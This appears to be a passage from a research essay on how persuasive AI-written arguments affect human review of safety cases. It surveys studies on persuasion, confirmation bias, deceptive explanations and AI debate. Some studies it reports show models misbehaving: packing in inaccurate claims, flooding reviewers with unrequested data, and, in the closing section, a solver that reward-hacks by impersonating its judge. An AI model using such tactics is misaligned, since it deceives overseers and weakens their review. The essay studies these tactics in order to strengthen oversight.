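The 2026 paper offers several explanations for why the number of claims would matter, but its data cannot separate them. Each claim might add a little weight. A larger number might make people more likely to encounter the one argument they find most appealing. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A reviewer with enough time could probably learn not to treat the number as a sign of strength. The appealing-argument explanation is more troubling for a panel, because five reviewers might approve a long safety case for five different reasons after each looked hard at only one part of it.

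### What happens to accuracy

The 2025 study also gives some evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more reliable. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that using ten times as much computation in pretraining would increase persuasiveness by only 1.6 points. They did not test whether the later version was also better at solving problems.

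The researchers also trained a model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for the Llama models they tried it on and made an 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but it also made the Llama models' claims slightly less accurate. The gain was much smaller for frontier models, about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies resembled one another.

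The instruction to pack in facts had a larger drawback, which was lower accuracy. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the later GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% under this one. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, models made 22.5 claims on average and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

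A search-enabled version of GPT-4o did the fact-checking. To validate the model's scores, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their scores correlated closely with its own (0.84), according to the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). All 198 messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the check is less informative about the models with the worst scores.

The inaccurate claims did not themselves make the models more persuasive, so they seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not improve. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost 5 percentage points but left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged. A developer who wants an accurate safety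 case can therefore work on accuracy directly, but a more persuasive draft is not necessarily more accurate.

Readers did little to correct for inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

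### From policy chats to safety review

None of these experiments measured a false acceptance rate. Whether Britain should adopt a policy has no established correct answer, and someone who changes their mind after learning 37 facts may be behaving sensibly if the facts are true. The experiments do show how far average opinion moves, and a simple model illustrates how such a shift could affect a decision.

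Suppose a reviewer accepts an argument if their confidence that it is sound reaches 70 out of 100. Before any persuasion, their confidence in flawed arguments averages 40 and their confidence in sound ones averages 80, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. If persuasion adds $s$ points to every argument, the false acceptance rate is

$$f = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{70-40-s}{20}\right)$$

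where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Shift in confidence | Flawed arguments accepted | Sound arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 69% |
| 8.3 points, as for elite debaters | 14% | 82% |
| 12.9 points, as for the models | 20% | 87% |

*The shifts come from the 2026 experiments. The reviewer is invented.*

Here, even a 4.6-point lead over a champion debater raises the false acceptance rate by about two fifths. The calculation assumes that flawed and sound arguments gain equally. Lay people did respond roughly equally to inaccurate and accurate claims, but a competent reviewer should be swayed less by flawed arguments, and perhaps less by arguments overall.

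How much less depends on the differences between the two settings, which do not all favour the reviewer.

| | Participants in the 2026 experiments | Safety case reviewers | Should reviewers be safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Members of the public | Usually specialists, though they may know less than the developer | Yes |
| Time to think | The chat ended after four minutes without a reply | Often weeks | Yes |
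| Access to evidence | Little chance to look anything up | Some can examine test results | Yes, if the developer grants access |
| Volume of material | About 300 words per reply | Sometimes hundreds of pages | No |
| Deadlines | Ten turns at most | Launch dates and limited budgets | No |

Ordinary familiarity with a subject does not seem to be much of a defence against persuasive models. In the one measurement that bears on expertise, the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, a reduction of less than a quarter. One cannot confidently extend this result to specialists, because someone who follows the news about housing policy knows much less than a housing economist. The figures also compare models with human persuaders, and do not show how far informed people moved in total.

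Reading a safety case as a fixed document should give reviewers some protection from persuasion. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A fixed document is more like the message, although much longer. Reviewers lose some of that protection if they can question the model that wrote the safety case.

Access to evidence is valuable only if reviewers use it, and a large number of claims makes this harder. If an argument depends on one false claim and a reviewer has time to check five claims chosen at random, the chance of checking the false one is 42% when there are 12 claims and 14% when there are 37. Reviewers do not actually choose at random, and a good one checks the claims the argument most depends on, provided the document makes clear which those are.

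Random checks work better as a test of the author's reliability. If 16% of the claims in a long document are inaccurate, five checks will find at least one inaccuracy 58% of the time. If 30% are inaccurate, they will find one 83% of the time. A reviewer who responds to a single invented fact by distrusting everything else would therefore do relatively well against the densest and least accurate texts. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects society at large to react similarly, trusting models less if they make up facts. People would first have to notice the made-up facts, and participants in the 2026 experiments mostly didn't. Fact-checking also misses arguments that draw a bad inference from true facts or explain a true fact wrongly.

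The closest evidence on professionals trying to check a model comes from a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when the consultants challenged a model's analysis, the model argued harder instead of reconsidering. It also flooded them with data and analyses they had not requested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes in an article from MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised".

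That conclusion goes too far. The commentator Stephen Downes points out that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and he doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model was not obviously misleading anyone by defending its recommendation. The fact that the model argued harder also doesn't mean that the consultants gave in. The study is still useful for showing what a reviewer might face, since answering objections with a flood of information is the same tactic that worked so well in the political conversations.

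### Why so little of this has shown up in elections

Tadepalli (2026), an economics and AI blogger, argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects one would expect from such persuasive models are missing outside the laboratory. He looks mainly at the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If late advertising had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that sent chatbot messages to voters got a response from 1.7% of them. He adds that the covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject failed to engage real audiences, and that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was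 replying.

Some of this evidence is weak, because many things decide an election, advertisements differ from conversations, and OpenAI's first report describes operations that used much older models. The response rate is the most informative number, and it is compatible with the experiments. Even if every voter who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average across all voters contacted would have moved by only 0.2 points.

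Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, gives the same reason for calm in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), arguing that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is hard. He cites an estimate by other researchers that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, and note that sustained text conversations like those they studied are difficult to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part.

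Safety review removes most of this obstacle, because the developer delivers the document and the reviewer's job is to read it. Tadepalli's second reason applies better to safety review. He thinks participants in experiments hold their views loosely and trust the source by default, whereas an outside reviewer whose task is to find gaps should start out suspicious. An employee reviewing their own company's model shortly before launch may be less suspicious.

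Reviewers, like voters, have limited attention. A reviewer who skims an appendix still has to give a verdict on the whole case, including the part they did not check, whereas a voter who ignores a message keeps the opinion they had.

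## Why readers accept false explanations

A reviewer who judges parts of an argument they did not check relies on false claims looking less convincing than true ones. If they usually do, persuasive writing mostly helps true conclusions and the threat is small. Truth's advantage is the difference between the share of sound arguments that reviewers accept and the share of flawed arguments they accept. If there is no difference, the review has achieved nothing, because flawed arguments are as common among those accepted as among those submitted.

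Accurate claims should be more persuasive than false ones, because a false claim must conflict with something the reader knows or can look up. But when nobody argues the other side, the author chooses which facts the reader sees. If the reader doesn't look beyond the text, a false claim only has to agree with those facts. The political conversations showed little sign that accurate claims had an advantage.

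### How large truth's advantage is

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". An extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes the preliminary experiment in detail. In that experiment, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question and answered again. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

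Participants' final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong. On that question, 72 gave the right answer, and the other 120, about 62%, accepted the wrong answer or stayed undecided. The overall accuracy implies that participants accepted about 82% of the model's correct answers, which is about 20 points higher than that 62%. Questioning the model typically multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by 4.5 when the answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

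Some of that advantage came from the model's inconsistency. In 20 of the 72 successful conversations, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer. In another 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from different lines of questioning, so about one participant in five detected the error by questioning. The rest were mostly luck or slips. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or holds false but consistent beliefs. Reviewers of a safety case have even fewer contradictions to find, because its author can remove them before anyone reads it.

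### Arguing for what one believes

True claims might also have an advantage because authors argue less well for claims they think are false. The original case for using debate to supervise models was based on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) tested a version of this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

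They first asked the models for their views on 300 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question five times, rephrased it, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models then argued for both positions, sometimes against each other and sometimes alone. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a human.

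All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had endorsed, both in debate and alone. However, when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for the two positions, without being told which one the model had endorsed, it tended to rate the arguments for the other position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate accounts, which is the case in people, but they are unsure whether the same applies to models.

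A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. When different models argued the same question, Haiku's verdicts favoured the same position 78% of the time in consultancy and about 85% in debate. The researchers think Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role, though they did not measure those beliefs. If Haiku shares many opinions with the other models, it would favour the positions they believe even if they argued no better for those positions than for the opposite ones. GPT-5 has opinions too, so its quality ratings aren't neutral either.

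Even if sincere authors have an advantage, it would do little to protect reviewers. A model that is wrong about a system's safety may believe what it writes, which is one possible reason Wen's probe failed. Developers also usually choose the conclusion in advance. If the quality ratings are right, a model with doubts about a system could write a clearer case for it, with better evidence, than a model that has no doubts.

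### Plausible reasoning and correct reasoning

Readers may take an explanation as evidence for a claim just because it sounds reasonable. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured this, with 589 Americans and 11,780 observations. Participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. One randomly chosen group received only a verdict, such as "This is false", while another also received an explanation, beginning "This is false because". Everyone saw both honest and deceptive feedback, where "deceptive" meant that the verdict was wrong.

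GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the sentence. The researchers filtered them for relevance and repetition and checked the facts and logic, which left one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ detectably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity. The amount of text, which mattered so much in the political conversations, therefore cannot explain differences between them.

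| | Effect on belief in false headlines | Effect on belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Logically invalid explanation compared with a valid one | −0.35 | −0.31 (not significant) |

*Regression estimates, in points on the five-point scale.*

Adding an explanation made a wrong verdict a little over 40% more effective for both kinds of headline. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. That comparison was not preregistered, and it measures how far ratings moved, regardless of direction. Someone who rates a true headline at 4.5 can move half a point towards the truth but 3.5 points away from it. Deceptive explanations may have changed ratings more because people had more room to move away from the truth,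 so the result doesn't show that false explanations are inherently more convincing. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that honest explanations had the advantage.

The last row of the table covers logical validity. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is true. For false headlines, invalidity reduced the benefit of an explanation by about as much as the average benefit itself, so an invalid explanation did roughly no better than a verdict alone. This is encouraging, because older research suggested that readers might not notice invalid reasoning. In a 1978 study that Danry and colleagues cite, people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one.

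The estimate for true headlines is also negative, but lower belief in a true headline means the deception worked better. Invalid explanations may therefore have misled people slightly more in those cases, although the difference could easily be chance. With only 28 headlines, some feature of the invalid explanations other than their invalidity could have produced the result for false headlines.

### What checking inferences can catch

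If readers do notice broken inferences and training makes them better at it, trained reviewers would catch more invalid arguments. They would still accept valid arguments with false premises, and an author who learned from their rejections would write more of those. Checking the inference still helps, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. A reviewer who has confirmed the inference can therefore spend the remaining time on the premises.

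Danry and colleagues give an example of an argument that mixes true facts with a false conclusion. An AI assistant claims that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, because freeze-drying and chromatography produce harmful emissions. Manufacturers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that these emit much greenhouse gas. The conclusion also doesn't follow, since nothing in the argument compares vaccine production with other sources of emissions. To be valid, the argument would need the premise that these two processes emit more than anything else, which few readers would accept if they saw it written down.

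A reviewer can do the same with a safety argument. "The model failed our tests, so it cannot do this in deployment" is invalid without the added premise that a model able to do this in deployment would have passed the tests. The reviewer can then ask what evidence supports that premise. The CrowdStrike example was damaging because it challenged a premise in this way. Writing out the missing premise keeps the reader from overlooking it in fluent prose, though it may still be hard to judge.

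A general ability to reflect may not protect people from deceptive explanations. In the headline experiment, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not detectably less affected by deceptive feedback. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points per standard deviation of self-rated knowledge). Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but people rated their knowledge after reading the feedback, so the explanation itself may have made them feel knowledgeable. Neither finding is strong evidence about the effect of measured expertise.

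### Trust earned by earlier answers

In the headline experiment, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the combined effect of verdict and explanation, for true and false headlines alike. People who reported more trust in the AI system were swayed more by wrong verdicts, but trust made no detectable difference to the extra effect of an explanation. This is some evidence that trust in a source and the appeal of its reasoning influence readers separately, so a reviewer who guards against one may still be swayed by the other.

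Trusting an explanation's author is often reasonable. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model was right 75% of the time and unaided participants 55%, so deferring to the model was a sensible way to score well. But it is a bad way to review, because someone who always defers has a false acceptance rate of 100%. If the author's accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, a reviewer who always defers also becomes 95% accurate but still catches none of the author's errors.

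This can make human oversight look better than it is. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the attempts at factual questions. Participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The reanalysis suggests that many people answered the questions they could and deferred on the rest. That strategy catches a model's mistake only when the person already knows the answer. (Harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations, so the numbers don't prove that people deferred.)

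One defence is to form a view before seeing the author's, which worked well for Zhou's model judge. The evidence on people comes from the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Ten others did the research without seeing the model's answer.

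The ten people who worked without the model's answer averaged 73%, about the same as the 73% to 74% for the 106 who saw it. But the ten varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model's answer pulled everyone towards the model's own accuracy. That would help weak reviewers and hold back strong ones, so strong reviewers would probably benefit most from working independently at first.

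Reviewers can also ask which subjects the author's track record covers. A model's being usually right about code or law is weak evidence that it is reliable on safety claims, which often concern rare events in future deployments. There may be few past safety claims with known outcomes to judge it by.

### Agreement with what the reader already believes

The 106 freelancers had time, internet access and a warning that the model was sometimes wrong. Their research nevertheless made them more confident in its answers on average, including the wrong ones. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so correct answers again had some advantage.

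One participant, who was ready to call a wrong answer 100% certain, explained that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another looked up each point the model had suggested, found that everything agreed with its answer, and concluded that the answer was right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

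It is not always a mistake to gain confidence from a search that finds no problem. Suppose a reader starts out 75% confident that an answer is right, and that a search would contradict a wrong answer with probability $d$ and never contradict a right one. If the search finds no contradiction, the reader's confidence should become

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\,(1-d)}$$

If readers find no contradiction, a thorough search ($d = 0.8$) justifies raising their confidence from 75% to 94%, while a weak one ($d = 0.2$) justifies only 79%. Readers who reason this way will still become more confident in some wrong answers, but their average confidence in wrong answers will fall. With the weak search, one reader in five finds the contradiction and drops to zero while the others rise to 79%, which brings the average down from 75% to about 63%.

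The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they apparently gave too much weight to searches that found nothing or to confirmation of side details. The model got only 12 of the questions wrong, so unusually misleading web pages about a few of them could have contributed to the rise. A reviewer can guard against this error by asking how likely a search was to find a flaw, if there was one, before being reassured that it found none.

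Suggestions from the author about what to check did not help. Half of the freelancers received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They did slightly worse in the first wave (72% against 74%), but that gap disappeared in the second, when the researchers paid $15 for almost every correct answer. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. Reviewers who let a safety case's author choose which parts they check may have the same problem, especially if the author doesn't know where the error is.

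Reading the case for the opposite answer helped more, at least when the model was wrong. In the preliminary experiment, half of the participants read a model-written argument for each of the two answers before they questioned GPT-3.5. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. But when the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. They also deferred to the model less in general. Questioning it multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others.

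This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Participants who had read both arguments were also less confident in a model that was usually right, which made their probabilities less accurate overall (a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). The extra doubt is probably still worthwhile in a safety review, where accepting a flawed argument can do far more harm than asking for another round of evidence.

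Safety reviewers may believe that a model is safe before they see any argument. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone assessing a highly capable model may assume that it is also safe, and may work for an organisation that wants it to be. Hiding the model's own claims from the reviewer would not remove this bias, since anyone can guess that a developer's safety case will conclude that the system is safe.

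Authors can also adapt their arguments to what readers believe. Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend after describing the judge as someone likely to disagree with them. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. A safety case's author cannot change its conclusion in this way, but can still choose premises and examples that will appeal to a particular reviewer.

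Specialists should do better than the people in these experiments, because they may already know the fact that contradicts a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues accept that the strong bias they found may not appear with expert judges or more demanding methods of review. Their two-argument method was a very simple form of debate, in which a model wrote one argument for each side and neither argument replied to the other. An error that the opposing argument did not mention could therefore go unchallenged unless the participant found it.

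## Whether an opposing debater exposes the flaw

In a debate, an opponent replies to the argument, so the assessor no longer has to find errors alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise models in 2018, on the premise that a lie is usually harder to sustain than to refute. A debater with a false conclusion has to defend every step of the reasoning, while the opponent only has to find one step that fails. The assessor can then examine only that step.

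If debate works, it removes much of the advantage of a long text, because an opponent who knows which claim is false can point it out.

An opposing debater exposes the flaw only if the debater finds it and the assessor recognises it once it is pointed out. The debater must also be less successful against sound arguments than against flawed ones, because a critic who can talk an assessor out of any argument doesn't help the assessor tell the two apart.

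A small formula combines these requirements. Take the flawed arguments that an assessor working alone would accept. Let $d$ be the share of them in which the opponent names a real flaw, and $v$ the share of those objections that the assessor upholds. Let $s$ be the share of sound arguments, also acceptable to the assessor alone, that a spurious objection defeats. Adding the opponent then multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound arguments among those accepted by

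$$\frac{1-dv}{1-s}$$

Suppose the opponent finds 60% of the flaws and the assessor upholds 70% of those objections. A false acceptance rate of 40% then falls to about 23%. If spurious objections defeat 5% of sound arguments, the ratio of flawed to sound falls by about two fifths. If they defeat 42%, the ratio does not change at all, and the debate has only made approval rarer. (The formula ignores flawed arguments that fall to a spurious objection.)

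In experiments between 2022 and 2024, whether debate helped the judge depended largely on whether the judge could read the source text. Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about long passages. Michael and colleagues then hid the passage from the judge, and debate between skilled people beat consultancy. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge verified quotations from it, as Julian Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found similar gains when models debated, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not reliably beat letting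 the judge answer alone. Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from the quotations, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. That benefit could still matter in a safety review if the opposing debater has seen test logs that the person deciding has not.

### What debate does for human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a recent model and no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and lost interest when the idea did not look viable.

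Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants picked the statement they believed, read the debate and picked again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one of the two statements and the participant could question it. The whole study had 507 participants, and each judged only one exchange.

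| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate corrected almost five people for each one it misled. Consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected, yet it raised confidence more than debate did.

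Accuracy was still low after debate, with 39 of the 92 participants, about 42%, choosing the false statement. A group of 92 people guessing at random would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The group's starting accuracy was also unusually low compared with the 48% average across all the human conditions, so some of the 16-point rise may be a drift back towards that average.

Two other groups in the same study read debates before discussing them with others, and their answers before the discussion are comparable. Across all three groups, totaling 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This is firmer evidence that debate helps, but the gain is about 10 points and 41% of the judgments are still wrong. High confidence was only a moderate safeguard, since one in four people who were at least 85% confident after a debate was wrong.

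Participants' prior beliefs strongly affected their accuracy. Before the debate, Carro and colleagues asked each participant about the general topic, for example whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft. Those with a true general belief went from 62% to 70% correct on the specific question. Those with a false one went from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. A reviewer who already expects the system to be safe may likewise need more than one good objection.

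The researchers also asked some participants a related question that the debate had not covered. These participants were 58% accurate, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over. The interval is 49% to 67%, so the result could also be chance.

### False acceptance with and without an opponent

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a topic on which people had firmer opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, for 448 debates and 448 consultancies about specific factual claims. GPT-4o argued and could cite reference articles, and the judges could ask questions in both conditions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

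Rahman and colleagues give separate counts for right and wrong consultants, so readers can calculate how often judges accepted each kind of position. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it doesn't show what happened when the consultant was wrong.

| | False position accepted | True position accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 39% | 62% |
| After consultancy | 63% | 84% |
| After debate | 30% | 70% |

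*Calculated from the session counts and accuracies that Rahman and colleagues report.*

The consultancy figures are very close to those from the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues (62% and 82%), which used a different model and different subjects. In both experiments, the truth had an advantage of about 20 points when readers heard only one side. With an opponent present, the advantage was 40 points.

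Debate made judges more sceptical of true positions too. Judges rejected 30% of true positions after debate, compared with 16% after consultancy. The trade-off is still favourable. If 30% of submitted arguments were flawed, these rates would leave about 24% of the accepted ones flawed after consultancy and 15% after debate.

The most worrying case for a reviewer is a confident author who contradicts the reviewer's correct first impression. In 140 consultancies, the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Judges gave up the right answer in about half of these, and those with mainstream views did so in 60%. Judges with mainstream views also gained the most from debate. For sceptical judges, debate's lead over consultancy was only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

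Specialists who can read the evidence should uphold more of the valid objections than members of the public would. But each judge in these experiments chose between two short statements, and finding one bad inference in a 500-page document is harder for an opponent than denying the other debater's statement.

### When a critic helps a model judge

Carro and colleagues found mixed results for model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Three other proprietary models did not change significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, about the level of guessing.

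The researchers suspect that the judges had little to gain because they had learned most of the facts in training. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, it started at 13% and debate lowered this to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model balances conflicting instructions.

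Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when a critic helps. They used programming problems and grid puzzles that the judge could see in full. One copy of a model wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree, so neither copy had to defend an answer it would not endorse. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy on the same solution.

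The table shows the change in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores poorly. The last column shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
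|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

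In the three pairings where debate helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the formula, $dv$ was well above zero and $s$ was close to zero.

In these pairings, unlike the others, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw the solution alone, and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge. The critic's presence also apparently led the judge to do less work, since the judge often stopped checking once the critic had spoken and merely summarised what each side had said.

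Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions were met in all three successful pairings and neither was met in the two failures, so the data cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by the same researchers that adds a set of maths problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

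If the explanation is right, it is moderately good news about authors who are persuasive but otherwise ordinary. The critic has to be better than the judge at spotting errors, but not better than the author, since here the author and critic were the same model. An outside reviewer of a safety case can therefore be useful without knowing the system as well as its developer does. But the people who make the decision also have to follow up the reviewer's objection. A committee that notes the disagreement without looking at the evidence is much like the gpt-oss judge.

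Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, removing all later replies left 94% to 99% of the judges' verdicts unchanged. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a review, at least when critics have not been trained to win.

When the critics made mistakes, they usually agreed with a wrong solution and rarely invented an objection to a correct one. An argument that misleads the critic will usually convince the judge too.

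### Training debaters to win

Unlike an untrained critic, a critic trained to win has a particular reason to invent objections, and debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it is a training method. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) suggests measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This is a sensible standard for training, because training will keep pushing models towards whatever answer persuades the judge.

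The first encouraging result came from the reading task with the hidden passage. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate itself. Judges became more accurate, which a 2023 attempt had failed to achieve. They assigned the sides, so the model had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested whether an opponent can protect a judge from exploitation by the model being trained. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model doing the rating.) In the baseline, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to hard competition maths problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times, and the share of votes in favour became the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only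 to measure the results.

The solver's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to add text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Zhou found a similar pattern with school maths.

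In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both, and the critic received the share of the votes that the solver lost. Training updated the model in both roles at once.

Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate thus gained roughly two percentage points, about 45% of the gap between the baseline and this ideal reward. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak afterwards, and that the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop training.

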